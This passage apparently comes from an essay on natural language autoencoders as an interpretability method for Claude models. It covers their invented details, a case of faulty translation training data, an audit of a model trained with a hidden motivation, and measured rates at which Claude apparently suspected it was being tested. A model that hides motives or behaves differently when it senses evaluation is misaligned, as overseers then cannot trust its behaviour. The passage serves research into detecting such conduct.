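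The false details show why reconstruction error can't determine which description is right. For a passage about a historical dynasty, an NLA's description might name a king the passage doesn't mention. This is probably because R produces similar activations whether or not the description includes the king. If the error is the same either way, the loss doesn't penalize including him. SAEs have the same problem when two dictionaries have equal loss, but an invented sentence can be more misleading than an odd latent because it reads like a finding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general themes were usually right even when details were wrong, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more reliable.

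NLAs can nevertheless return answers that nobody proposed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to questions in English. Well before the model wrote any Russian, the NLA descriptions suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply. The descriptions had supplied the hypothesis, and the team used a theory-directed experiment to rule out a simpler explanation, that the word "vodka" in one prompt had triggered the Russian. They replaced it with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. Waters describes research programmes that combine exploration with theory-directed experiments in much the same way.

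The team tested discovery more systematically with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a hidden motivation. Automated auditors had to identify the motivation from the model's odd behaviour, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that auditors with NLAs succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts without access to the training data that caused the behaviour. Auditors without NLAs succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. The NLAs and the SAEs in the comparison had been trained only on generic text, so the advantage didn't come from data about the motivation. Even with NLAs, auditors failed in most attempts, and the test covers only one artificial case.

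Researchers can also use NLAs to look for a concept chosen in advance, as they would with a probe. Anthropic searched the descriptions for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. Such signs appeared in 16 per cent of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, on 26 per cent of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and in less than 1 per cent of real conversations that users had agreed to share. The same method had pointed to the faulty translations, so whether the work was hypothesis-driven depended on the question researchers asked.

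These percentages are hard to check because nobody can directly observe what the model suspects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the signs became less frequent when they made the tests more realistic, which supports their interpretation. They also edited a description of a planned rhyme, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusting related words. Adding the resulting change to the activation altered the rhyme as intended about half the time. This is evidence that the descriptions capture something the model uses, though not that every sentence in them does. Training several NLAs from differently written summaries would help show which claims come from the activations and which from the summaries.
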